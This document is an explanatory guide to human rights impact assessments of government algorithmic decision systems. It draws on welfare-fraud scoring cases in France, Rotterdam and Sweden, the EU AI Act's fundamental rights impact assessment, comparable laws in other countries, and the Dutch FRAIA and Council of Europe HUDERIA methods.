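# Assessing the human rights impact of government AI decision systems

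## What is a human rights impact assessment, and which rights are at stake?

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured process for finding out which human rights a project may harm, whose, how badly, and whether the people in charge can avoid or justify the harm. Companies in industries such as mining and garment manufacturing were the first to use these assessments. Since the late 2010s, human rights bodies have pressed for their use on decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people or guides the officials who make them. Governments use these systems to decide who gets benefits, whom to investigate for fraud, and where to send police.

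*Une mère isolée et précaire fragilisée par un contrôle ciblé* (Geiger, Pénicaud and Sé, 2023) describes the case of a 50-year-old divorced mother in France, whom the reporters call Juliette. She was living on about €900 a month in benefits when, in January 2023, she received a letter announcing a home inspection. An inspector from the family benefits office went through her bank statements and found about €1,500 from her brothers and sisters, who had helped her visit their dying father, and about €400 for cleaning work. The inspector told her she should have declared it all. A letter dated the next day demanded €2,864 and gave no breakdown. Repayments left her with less than €400 a month in benefits, and the office rejected her complaint after four months. Juliette believed the office had picked her at random, but nearly 70 percent of these inspections start from a high risk score, a number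 the agency's software gives a person to express how likely error or fraud is. The reporters reconstructed her score and found that her separation, her teenage child, her low and irregular income and her high rent had made it one of the highest.

By the agency's own measure this was a success, because the score pointed to a file in which the inspector found undeclared money. People carrying out an HRIA would also ask whether any law allowed the agency to score her, and whether being a single mother should raise the score. They would ask whether there was a gentler way to find the same mistakes, whether she could have learned of the score and disputed it, and how living on under €400 in benefits affects a household with a 14-year-old. They should ask these questions before the first inspection. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European national human rights institutions, wants regulators to make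 preventing violations the primary purpose of such assessments.

### What decision systems do

Flagging a person means selecting them for investigation or extra checks. The French system operates on a very large scale, with 32 million people living in households that receive a benefit from the agency, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). Officials who run flagging systems tend to argue that a flag does no harm in itself, because a person makes the decision. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch public algorithm register, states that the city's model only helped to choose whom to invite for an interview, and that an income consultant then judged whether the person was entitled to benefits. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024), the official in charge of the fraud algorithm at Sweden's Social Insurance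 Agency gave reporters the same defence.

The defence is weaker than it sounds, because an investigation can harm people even when no human reviewer makes a bad final decision. In Sweden the agency delayed payments during investigations, and Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) describes investigators who can trawl a claimant's social media, obtain data from banks and schools, and interview the neighbours. In Rotterdam the algorithm selected Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill 61-year-old, who had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The city took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), an investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports. Ceelie was a false positive, a person flagged although nothing was wrong.

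Other systems decide eligibility or amounts directly. Ontario automated its eligibility decisions for social assistance in 2014. A year later, the province's auditor general reported 1,132 cases of errors in eligibility and payments, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. The United Nations' *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019) gives these figures and lists similar failures in several other countries. Human Rights Watch describes an Ontario recipient who received a letter saying their benefits would end because they had left the province, though they had never left. Such an error is a wrongful refusal when it denies an eligible person a benefit or gives them too little.

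Police forces use software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, and direct patrols and checks accordingly. Alston listed algorithmic predictive policing among the practices that were becoming normal in richer countries by 2019. Unlike a benefit claimant, a resident of a heavily patrolled street has not applied for anything and has no decision letter to appeal against, a difference that matters to an assessor.

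### Fixed rules and statistical models

Some decision systems apply rules that people wrote. Australia's Online Compliance Intervention, launched in 2016, compared the fortnightly income claimants reported with figures from their employers and sent debt notices when they differed. The formula made no allowance for income that rises and falls, so casual and seasonal workers received incorrect debt notices. Working through one casual worker's year on paper would have been enough to find this fault. Faults in fixed rules are dangerous because the system repeats them in many cases. According to Human Rights Watch, software in Michigan automatically treated income discrepancies as evidence of unemployment fraud, and the state agency later found that about 44,000 of 62,784 fraud findings were wrong.

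A statistical model has no such rule to check. Developers feed in past cases, and the software extracts patterns from them. Rotterdam's model, which the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) examines, drew on 12,707 earlier investigations and used 315 facts about each person. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ended in a value. The software combined these values into a score between 0 and 1, and the city treated the top tenth of claimants as high risk. Ceelie tried a reconstruction of the model, in which an average claimant scored 0.3483. Entering that she had no plan for finding work raised the score to 0.4174, and entering twenty years at the same address lowered it to 0.3891. Changing the sex from male to female raised it to 0.5123. Her final score was 0.643.

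This could happen without any official in Rotterdam deciding that women deserve more suspicion. The pattern came from the data, which had gaps. They covered 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, yet being young raised scores more than any other factor. Assessors would not find such a fault by reading the code. They need a bias test, which compares a system's errors or selections across groups of people. They also need to know how officials chose the past cases, because the software will reproduce any bias in that choice.

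### The rights involved

Assessors measure a system against rights that states have already accepted, mainly in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and two treaties of 1966, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The European Union has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) count 23 rights identified in the EU's AI Act and argue that the effects of AI extend beyond them. A few rights come up in nearly every case involving a government decision system.

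The right to social security, in Article 9 of the economic and social covenant, requires states to keep eligibility criteria reasonable, proportionate and transparent, and to cut benefits only on reasonable grounds, under national law and with due process. In Serbia, many people, particularly Roma and people with disabilities, lost social assistance after the government introduced a data system called the Social Card registry. Amnesty International's *Global* (2024) recounts that they struggled to pay bills and buy food. Assessors look beyond the loss of benefits itself because it can soon affect people's access to food and housing.

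Article 17 of the civil and political covenant prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Amnesty International reports that Danish welfare authorities track where claimants live and work, their travel history, their health records and their ties to foreign countries. A Danish algorithm called Really Single puts people in unusual living arrangements at risk of investigation, including married couples who live apart because of a disability. Alston worries that such systems in effect make claimants give up their right to privacy to get social security, which is also a right.

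Non-discrimination runs through both covenants, and the ways of breaching it differ in how easily an assessor can spot them.

- Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic. The Dutch tax authorities used nationality as a risk factor for childcare benefit fraud, as Amnesty International's *Social Protection in the Digital Age* (2024) notes. A list of the system's variables is enough to expose this.
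- Indirect discrimination comes from a neutral requirement that hits one group harder. India's Aadhaar identity system checks fingerprints before people collect food rations, and Human Rights Watch found that the check fails more often for older people and manual labourers, whose fingerprints have worn down.
- Discrimination by proxy depends on a proxy, a seemingly neutral variable that stands in for a protected characteristic. Rotterdam's model had no field for ethnicity, but it had 20 variables on how well a person speaks Dutch. People who struggled with the language were twice as likely to be up for investigation as fluent speakers.

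Rotterdam removed some proxies after an external audit but left others in, which suggests that removing them one variable at a time is hard.

Fair procedure means that people learn the case against them, can answer it, and get a decision from someone who has considered the answer. The office fell well short of that when it demanded €2,864 from Juliette without explaining which sums it had counted. Effective remedy means that someone can correct a wrong. Claimants in Sweden did not know that an algorithm had flagged them, so they could not challenge the flag, whatever formal appeal rights they had.

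### When may a government limit a right?

Most of these rights can be limited. A benefits office, for example, has to look at some bank statements. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant on civil and political rights, accepts an interference with privacy only if a law specifies the circumstances in detail and the interference is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Lawyers, especially in Europe, usually apply this test in five steps, in order. A measure that fails any step is unlawful.

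The first step is to check for a legal basis, because governments have often lacked one. Alston found that the Dutch risk-profiling system SyRI initially had none, and that India first rolled out Aadhaar without a legal framework. The next step is to check for a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud clearly is one, but Alston thinks governments frequently overstate the amount of fraud, and an inflated figure will distort the later weighing.

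Suitability means that the measure serves its aim. This requirement can be decisive for statistical models. Rotterdam's own evaluation documents indicated that, by some metrics, its model did little better than picking people at random. Intruding on people to detect fraud is hard to justify if the system detects little of it.

Necessity means that no less harmful measure would do the job about as well, so the assessor has to look beyond the software. In Rotterdam, many violations of welfare rules stemmed from a duty to report small changes at once, through a procedure that many claimants did not understand. From 2020 the city made its welfare rules easier to follow and allowed larger gifts from family and friends. It issued 2,400 penalties in 2019 and 749 in 2021. Other things also changed in those years, so the drop doesn't show how much the simpler rules achieved, but simpler rules are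 still an alternative that the assessor can compare with the algorithm.

The last step of the proportionality test, called proportionality in the narrow sense, weighs what the public gains against what the affected people lose. There is no formula for this, and the outcome depends heavily on which facts the assessor considers. An assessor who leaves out a system's failures will find almost any system proportionate. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar with some caveats, holding that registering people's biometric data intruded only minimally on privacy. Human Rights Watch, however, found that some eligible families had gone without subsidised grain because ration shops could not register their fingerprints.

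### HRIAs and their neighbours

Several other assessments overlap with the HRIA, and officials sometimes treat them as interchangeable. They differ in subject, timing and author.

| Assessment | What it covers | When | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRIA | Any human right the system may harm | Before use, and again during use | The organisation using the system, with human rights experts and affected people |
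| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Rights at risk in one particular use of a high-risk AI system | Before first use | Public bodies and some others, under Article 27 of the EU AI Act |
| Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) | Aims, data, algorithm and rights, through a Dutch questionnaire | While a project is taking shape | A mixed team in guided discussion |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | Risks from handling personal data | Before risky processing | The organisation responsible for the data |
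| Equality impact assessment | Effects on groups that equality law protects | Before a policy decision | The public body's own staff |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Risks of the system, often through a scored questionnaire | Usually before launch | The department or company that builds or buys it |
| Audit | Code, data, records and results | Usually during or after use | Auditors, regulators or researchers outside the project |

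The boundaries between these assessments are blurry in practice. European law defines the DPIA broadly enough to cover other rights, but data processing triggers it, and a rule about declaring family gifts can easily be missed. Canada built one of the first "algorithmic impact assessments" for its federal government, but the label has no settled meaning, as Nonnecke and Dawson (2022) point out in *Human rights impact assessments for AI*. They worry mainly that if full scrutiny applies only to high-risk systems and developers choose the category, developers have a reason to pick a low one. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Key principles for human rights impact assessment of digital business activities* identifies the focus on risk to people as the HRIA's distinctive feature. A project team's ordinary risk register, by contrast, mostly covers budgets, deadlines and lawsuits.

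Sweden's Social Insurance Agency received several of these findings separately. In 2018, a state inspectorate concluded from the agency's data that its algorithm did not meet the standard of equal treatment, but the agency rejected the analysis. In 2020, the agency's own data protection officer warned that it had no legal basis for profiling people. An HRIA could have considered both findings together with the delayed payments, though this probably would not have changed anything, given that the agency had rejected the inspectorate's analysis. The agency suspended the system only in November 2025, after the national data protection authority intervened, Computer Weekly reported.

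### From business practice to public software

The business version of the HRIA resembled environmental and social impact assessments, but Latonero and Agarwal explain in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (2021) that its benchmarks come from international human rights law, which limits the trade-offs an organisation may accept. The practice became better established in 2011, when John Ruggie, whom the UN Secretary-General had appointed to investigate companies' effects on human rights, wrote the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The principles call on companies to assess their actual and potential impact on human rights and to act on what they find, but do not prescribe a method.

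Technology companies took up HRIAs, with mixed results. Facebook commissioned one on its role in Myanmar only after UN investigators had found genocide there, and Latonero and Agarwal judge that the assessment still did not adequately address the platform's gravest effects. In 2018 David Kaye, the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, stressed the importance of HRIAs in designing new digital products. *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020) adapted the Danish Institute's general toolbox for this purpose.

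Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, while states have binding treaty duties, including the duty to provide social security. Benefit claimants also can't go elsewhere if they are dissatisfied, as a company's customers can. A state cannot hand its duty to a contractor. Accenture built the first version of Rotterdam's model, and a private company paid out South Africa's social grants from 2012, but under the economic and social covenant the state remains responsible for schemes that others operate.

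Alston's report to the UN General Assembly in October 2019 did much to extend this argument to welfare software. He drew on some 60 submissions, including from 22 governments, and described "digital welfare states" that use data to predict, surveil and punish as well as to pay benefits. He was struck by how little attention governments gave to legality. Ministers had made crucial decisions without consultation, and departments had justified going digital as a merely administrative change. Any cost-benefit analyses left out dignity, autonomy and privacy because these have no price.

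The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute have since produced *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* for public authorities. It sets out five phases, and its main requirement is that the assessment inform the decision whether to deploy a system, not merely justify it afterwards.

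## What does the law require governments to assess?

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which creates the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), is the closest legal requirement to a full HRIA. The EU adopted it in 2024, but it does not apply until December 2027, so it has almost no track record. Until then, public bodies work under older or narrower duties. The most important of these in Europe is the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). These duties differ most in what happens when a public body skips the assessment or the assessment finds a serious harm.

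### Who must carry out a FRIA

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. Article 27 requires deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so in a welfare case the duty falls on the benefits agency even if a contractor built the software. The article covers bodies governed by public law and private bodies that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page, which reproduces the Act's own explanation, gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples. Banks and insurers must also carry out a FRIA when they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

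The duty covers only high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. These systems include AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 27 also applies to the listed systems used in policing, migration and the courts. *EU AI Act unpacked 6*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the only listed area exempt from the duty is critical infrastructure, such as software that manages road traffic or the water supply.

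Several kinds of decision system can still go unassessed. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules people wrote, so a European copy of Australia's debt-notice formula would probably not need a FRIA. In December 2025, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) urged a broad reading of the definition because even less complex systems can discriminate.

Providers can also decide that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, so a system that scores claimants for risk should not qualify, but the provider makes that judgement first. FRA wants the Commission and national authorities to monitor closely how providers use the exemption.

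The wording of Annex III is also open to interpretation. An agency could argue that a score that only selects claimants for inspection does not evaluate eligibility, much as officials in Sweden and Rotterdam defended their flags. The policing entries concern judgements about individuals, so a program that only forecasts where burglaries will happen appears to fall outside them. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to finish them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

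### What the assessment has to contain

The European Commission's *Article 27* page gives the six elements of a FRIA. For a risk score like the one that sent an inspector to Juliette, the French benefits agency would have to:

- describe the process in which it uses the score, here the selection of households for inspection;
- state over what period and how often it will use the system;
- identify the people and groups whom the system is likely to affect, such as single parents with irregular incomes;
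- set out the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information that the provider must supply;
- describe how people will oversee the system, in line with the provider's instructions;
- plan what it will do if a harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

An honest answer about groups and risks would have to address the extra suspicion that falls on single mothers. But Article 27 leaves out most of the proportionality test. It does not require an agency to assess whether any law permits the scoring, whether the score finds much fraud, or whether simpler rules would prevent as many mistakes. An agency could complete all six elements for a system with no legal basis, and the article does not oblige it to conclude whether to go ahead.

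Consultation is optional. Recital 96 suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate, but the binding text doesn't mention them. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises Article 27's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards and calls for active participation in FRIAs.

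The duty applies to the first use of a system. The deployer must then update the assessment if it "considers" that one of the elements has changed, so an agency that never checks for changes may never find a reason to update. In similar cases, a deployer may also rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's own impact assessment. That saves a small municipality some work, but a company that sells the same software to fifty towns won't know how each town's inspectors treat the people the software flags.

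Deployers will have to answer through a standard questionnaire, which exists only as a draft. The European Commission announced the draft on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* and invited comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office, the Commission body that helps to enforce the Act, drafted it with input from FRA and asked for deployers to test it on one of their own systems. The draft follows the structure of Article 27, so it will probably inherit the gaps in that article's list unless the consultation changes it. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had proposed the key elements of a model template more than two years earlier.

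### Who sees a FRIA, and what happens without one

The deployer sends the completed template to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or reply to it. If the authority has authorised a system for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, the deployer may be exempt from sending the results, but it still has to do the assessment.

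Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database and include a summary of the findings of the fundamental rights impact assessment, but nobody has to publish the assessment itself. Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, and their entries do not include the summary. Someone flagged by a border system therefore can't use the database to find out whether anyone assessed the system.

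The law is stricter for live facial recognition by police in public places. Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, allows its authorisation only if the police have completed a FRIA, so a missing assessment blocks the system, at least on paper.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request the documents they need. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, routes these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. The requesting bodies keep any direct powers that other laws give them.

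The penalty for skipping a FRIA depends on the country. Article 99 of the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for breaches of listed articles, but Article 27 isn't among them. The Omnibus added breaches of Article 25 on cooperation between suppliers to that list, but not breaches of Article 27. Member states must set penalties for any infringement, but each decides how far to fine its own public authorities. A market surveillance authority can order the correction or withdrawal of a system that endangers fundamental rights, whether or not a FRIA exists. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, however, several member states had not yet appointed the authorities they need in the summer of 2026.

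### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. Article 27 now applies from 2 December 2027, and no system legally counts as high-risk until then. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. A Council of the EU working paper on the proposal acknowledged that related duties, such as the Article 86 duty to explain individual decisions, would have no practical effect during the delay.

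The high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system that was on the market or in use before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a deadline the Omnibus carried over from the original Act. The grace period applies to the type and model of a system, not to each copy. On that reading, a city could buy an established scoring product in 2029, start using it, and put off its FRIA until the following summer.

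EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the European digital rights network and eight partner organisations, warns that the delay gives providers a reason to put systems on the market before the new deadline. It is also unclear how a duty to assess "prior to deploying" applies to software an agency has used for a decade. The natural reading is that the agency must produce a FRIA by August 2030. By then it would have years of real results to examine.

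### Should a FRIA lean on a DPIA?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for nearly all large-scale profiling of benefit claimants. Under the 2024 wording of Article 27 of the EU AI Act, where a DPIA already met one of the obligations of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the FRIA was to "complement" it. Since the Omnibus, the deployer may instead cross-reference the DPIA in the FRIA or copy in the relevant parts. The AI Office's template must allow both options.

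EDRi and its partners, including Amnesty International and ECNL, welcomed the FRIA's survival after industry pressure to remove or replace it. They fear that deployers will now claim that their DPIA covers everything, cross-reference it and never do the rest of the FRIA. A good DPIA considers all fundamental rights, but EDRi observes that most organisations focus on data security. Automation itself, a system's design or the use of non-personal data can also cause harm, and better encryption would not have helped the Ontario recipient who got a letter about leaving the province.

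The case for allowing cross-references is also strong. An agency that has described its data, purposes and safeguards in a DPIA gains nothing by describing them again in different words, and staff who have to copy text between forms have less time to talk to claimants. EDRi accepts that there is no problem where the DPIA covers the same point. The DPIA is also more demanding in one respect, because the GDPR requires an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not list. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form, combines the two assessments, with sections on legal basis, necessity and proportionality, and the opinion of the people whose data the system uses. An agency that filled it in carefully would produce a better assessment than one that answered only the six elements of Article 27.

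The Omnibus text doesn't permit the shortcut that EDRi fears. Deployers may cross-reference a DPIA only where it already meets an obligation in Article 27, and a DPIA that omits a group of affected people doesn't meet the obligation to identify them. Whether deployers respect that limit will depend on how much the template requires them to write themselves and whether an authority reads what they write.

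### How other legal duties compare

Outside the AI Act, the duties range from a century-old idea of lawful administration to brand-new AI statutes, and they fall on different people.

| Duty | Who assesses | Who sees the result | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRIA (EU AI Act, from December 2027) | The public body that uses the system | The market surveillance authority; the public gets a summary, except for police and migration systems | National penalties, which vary |
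| DPIA (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | The data protection authority on request, or beforehand if a high risk remains; no duty to publish | Fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of turnover, though countries may spare public bodies; the authority can ban the processing |
| Public sector equality duty (Britain) | The public body | Publication rules differ between England, Scotland and Wales | A court can quash the decision |
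| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | The federal department | The public, on a government website | Internal measures under Treasury Board policy |
| Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe) | Whoever each state's own law names | States report to a conference of the parties | No penalty for the body that failed to assess |
| Memorandum M-25-21 (United States) | The federal agency | Agency officials, and the White House budget office if it asks | The agency must stop using the system, unless it grants itself a waiver |
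| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Suppliers of high-impact AI, who must make an effort to do so | No fixed recipient | No penalty; public bodies should favour products that have an assessment |

Britain's duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, covers the broadest range of technology but one of the narrowest ranges of rights. Public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality in everything they do, so the duty applies to a spreadsheet as much as to a statistical model. It doesn't require a written assessment, but an authority without one will struggle to prove that it considered these needs. Poverty is not a protected characteristic under the Act, and a system that wrongly cuts everyone's benefits equally may raise no equality issue.

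Canada's directive, which has applied to federal departments since 2020, also covers software that follows fixed rules. A department would therefore have to assess a formula like Australia's. It answers a scored questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and must publish the results. The directive does not bind provinces such as Ontario, which run much of the welfare system.

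In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It gave federal agencies a year to put safeguards in place, including testing before use and an impact assessment that covers privacy and civil rights. The memorandum does not cover state agencies such as Michigan's. It also applies only where an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, so an agency that uses scores to select people for investigation can argue that the investigator's findings are the basis.

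South Korea's act, which took effect in January 2026, assigns the assessment to the supplier, who knows the software but may not know the people it will affect. The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, would require states to identify and reduce risks to human rights throughout a system's life. The Council has published a voluntary method for doing this. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number by late 2025.

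### Which duties can stop a system?

On paper, M-25-21 sets the bluntest requirement, that an agency must stop using a high-impact system if the agency cannot meet the minimum safeguards for it. But the agency decides which systems are high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical operations. A later administration can also withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress, and M-25-21 itself replaced one that was only a year old.

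Canada's original directive required approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, before a department could run a system at the highest impact level. Systems at the two lowest levels needed no special approval, so the department's own answers to the questionnaire are important. Courts enforce the British duty later, when someone brings a case against the public body. A judge can quash a decision made without due regard to equality, but the body can often reconsider, document its reasons and make the same decision again.

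The Korean assessment produces only a document, and in most cases the FRIA will too. Either document can still be useful to a journalist, a regulator or a claimant's lawyer who obtains it.

The GDPR is the only law in the table that can require an organisation to consult an independent regulator before launch. The organisation must consult the data protection authority if a DPIA shows a high risk that it can't reduce. The authority normally has eight weeks to give advice, and it can forbid the processing. But the organisation judges the remaining risk itself, so an agency that rates the risk as moderate, for example because a human makes the final decision, doesn't have to consult the authority. The authority can still intervene after launch, as Sweden's eventually did with the Social Insurance Agency's algorithm.

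## How is an assessment carried out, step by step?

The methods available to public bodies for assessing decision systems differ a great deal. In the Dutch method, FRAIA, a team discusses a fixed list of questions. HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe offers as voluntary guidance, sets out steps for finding harms and rating them, usually in words. Canadian federal departments fill in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which converts their answers into points.

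Suppose a Dutch agency pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and loses money when people don't report a rise in income. It plans to use a statistical model, built from the files of past investigations, to flag 2,000 claims a year for a check. A check takes six weeks on average, and the agency withholds payments until it is finished.

### FRAIA: a discussion in a fixed order

Utrecht University developed FRAIA for the Dutch interior ministry. The original version, officially translated as the Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), has four parts: why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and algorithm it will use, how it will use the output, and which fundamental rights are at stake. The current version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* by Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), keeps these parts and adds a fifth,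 in which the team weighs everything up. It also marks the questions that correspond to Article 27 of the AI Act, so a Dutch public body can use FRAIA as its FRIA. The update draws on experience within government, according to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026). *FRAIA in action* by Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) had already drawn lessons from 15 projects.

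The team should consist of four to seven people who meet in person. It must include a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer who can research fundamental rights. The accompanying guide, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), recommends including at least two people who understand the technology, so that the others don't depend on one person's account of it. It also recommends a discussion leader with no stake in the project. Someone types each answer on a shared screen, and the group approves it before moving on. The meetings take five or six hours in total, ideally spread over several weeks, and the lawyer does research in between.

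An agency can complete a FRAIA without claimants taking part. The team may invite an interest group or citizens' representatives, or collect their views separately. In the housing case, a tenants' organisation could probably explain quickly what six weeks without benefit does to a household, but the agency doesn't have to consult one.

In the first part, the team writes down the problem, the aim, the public values that the algorithm may serve or damage, and who is responsible. It checks whether the AI Act prohibits the system and whether the task has a legal basis. It also explains how the agency would get rid of the algorithm if it no longer wanted it, which few project plans cover.

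The second part covers the data and the technology. For a statistical model, the team has to explain where the training data came from and whether they represent the people the agency will use the model on. The housing agency's files come from claims that inspectors once found suspicious, so they don't represent all 40,000 households. The team also chooses a measure of quality, decides what result is good enough, and describes what happens to people when the algorithm makes a mistake.

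The third part covers how the agency uses the output. The team describes which decisions depend on it, whether staff can depart from it, how claimants can report that something seems wrong, and whether the agency might later use the algorithm for something else. Gerards and colleagues write that unwanted effects always come from how an algorithm is used, not from the algorithm itself. That seems wrong for a model like Rotterdam's, which had learned a bias against women. But the advice that follows from it, to examine how the algorithm is used, is sound for the housing agency, because the worst harm there comes from the rule that stops payments during a check, and that rule is not in the code.

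The team should also discuss problems that existed before the algorithm, such as people failing to report a higher income because the form is confusing. When the team can't answer a question, it records an action point and the name of the person who will deal with it.

### The rights questions, applied to the housing model

**Which rights and which groups?** In the fourth part, the team brainstorms which rights the algorithm might affect, then narrows the list to those it will realistically affect. Gerards and colleagues tell every team to check equal treatment, data protection and fair procedure, because algorithms nearly always affect them. As a rule of thumb, the team adds one or two rights specific to the policy area. Here it adds the right to social security, because the agency holds back money for rent. The team should also record effects that help people. For example, a claimant owes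 less if their mistake is found after two months instead of two years.

The affected groups, which the team has already listed in the third part, include people whose income changes every month, people who have recently moved, and households with a migration background. Suppose a bias test on old files shows that the model would flag 600 of the 6,000 households with a migration background (10 percent) and 1,400 of the other 34,000 (about 4 percent). According to Digital Government, Dutch organisations have also had a technical agreement since July 2026, NTA 8047, with practical steps for managing bias in profiling algorithms.

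**Does a specific law settle it?** The lawyer now checks the AI Act, data protection law, equal treatment law and any relevant court rulings. Dutch equal treatment law does not always cover one-sided acts of government, such as fines, but its ban on discrimination by race or ethnicity does apply to social security. The housing agency therefore must show that it meets the law's conditions for justifying a difference in treatment.

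If legislation or case law gives a clear answer, the team may skip the next three sets of questions and go straight to the closing part. This saves time, but it means one lawyer's reading of the law can determine whether the team fully discusses less harmful alternatives. Suppose the lawyer finds no complete answer in this case.

**How severe is the harm?** The team first rates how close the affected aspect of the right is to its core, meaning the reason for protecting the right. It then rates how much of the right people have left, and combines the two ratings. Gerards and colleagues illustrate the extremes with privacy. An app that suggests a quiet cycle route infringes privacy lightly, because the choice of route is far from the core of privacy and a cyclist can ignore the suggestion. An algorithm that uses data on people's sexual behaviour to exclude them as blood donors is a serious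 infringement.

Housing benefit is part of what people need for a minimum standard of living, which is close to the core of the right to social security, and the affected household gets none of it for six weeks. The difference by migration background makes the infringement more severe, because Gerards and colleagues consider unequal treatment on a protected ground almost always serious, whatever other interests are involved. The team therefore rates the infringement as serious.

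**Will it work well enough?** A serious infringement requires strong evidence that the algorithm will achieve its aim. In the agency's test, 300 of the 2,000 claims the model flagged had an error, compared with 200 in a random sample of the same size. The agency would stop payments to 1,700 households whose claims had no errors, and would correct 100 more claims than if it had picked them at random.

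The team must now say whether it is reasonable to use the algorithm, given its expected effectiveness and the severity of the harm. The housing agency's answer should be no, because the algorithm has 85 percent false positives, does only slightly better than chance and leads to a loss of rent money. Gerards and colleagues say that many false positives can rule out an algorithm that seriously infringes a right. They give no number for "many", but the agency doesn't need one to decide this case. A team that answers no must stop and start again.

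**Is there a less harmful way?** Suppose the agency returns with a milder design that keeps paying during the check and drops variables until the model flags both groups at similar rates. The team now rates the infringement as medium and can accept weaker evidence of effectiveness, but it still has to ask whether the agency could reach its aim without the algorithm. For example, the agency could compare claims with payroll records and write to people whose figures differ, asking them to confirm their income. If that finds about as many errors, the team should reject the design again, even if the letters cost slightly more. A team that has rated an infringement as serious has even less discretion, because Gerards and colleagues do not accept an algorithm as necessary in that case when a realistic and less burdensome alternative exists.

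If the team finds that the letters uncover far fewer errors, it moves on to the closing part, where it lists the interests on both sides, including the agency's costs, and writes advice on whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions. A responsible official or politician, who does not have to follow the advice, then decides and must consciously accept or reject any remaining risks.

Some systems should fail much earlier. In the first part of the assessment, the team finds out whether the AI Act prohibits the system. If it does, the organisation may not use it. If the model used ethnicity itself to score risk, Gerards and colleagues say there would be virtually no possible justification, however much money the system recovered.

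### HUDERIA: rating harms in words

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements: a context-based risk analysis, engagement with affected people, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Organisations may change the order or use only some of the elements. When the Council published this edition in April, it had not yet finished the detailed question lists for engagement.

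In the context analysis, a team with mixed expertise collects facts about the sector, the technology and how staff will use it. The team lists the people the system may affect and the rights involved, and makes a first estimate of the risks. The process can end here if the risk is low or if the organisation rejects the system as incompatible with human rights.

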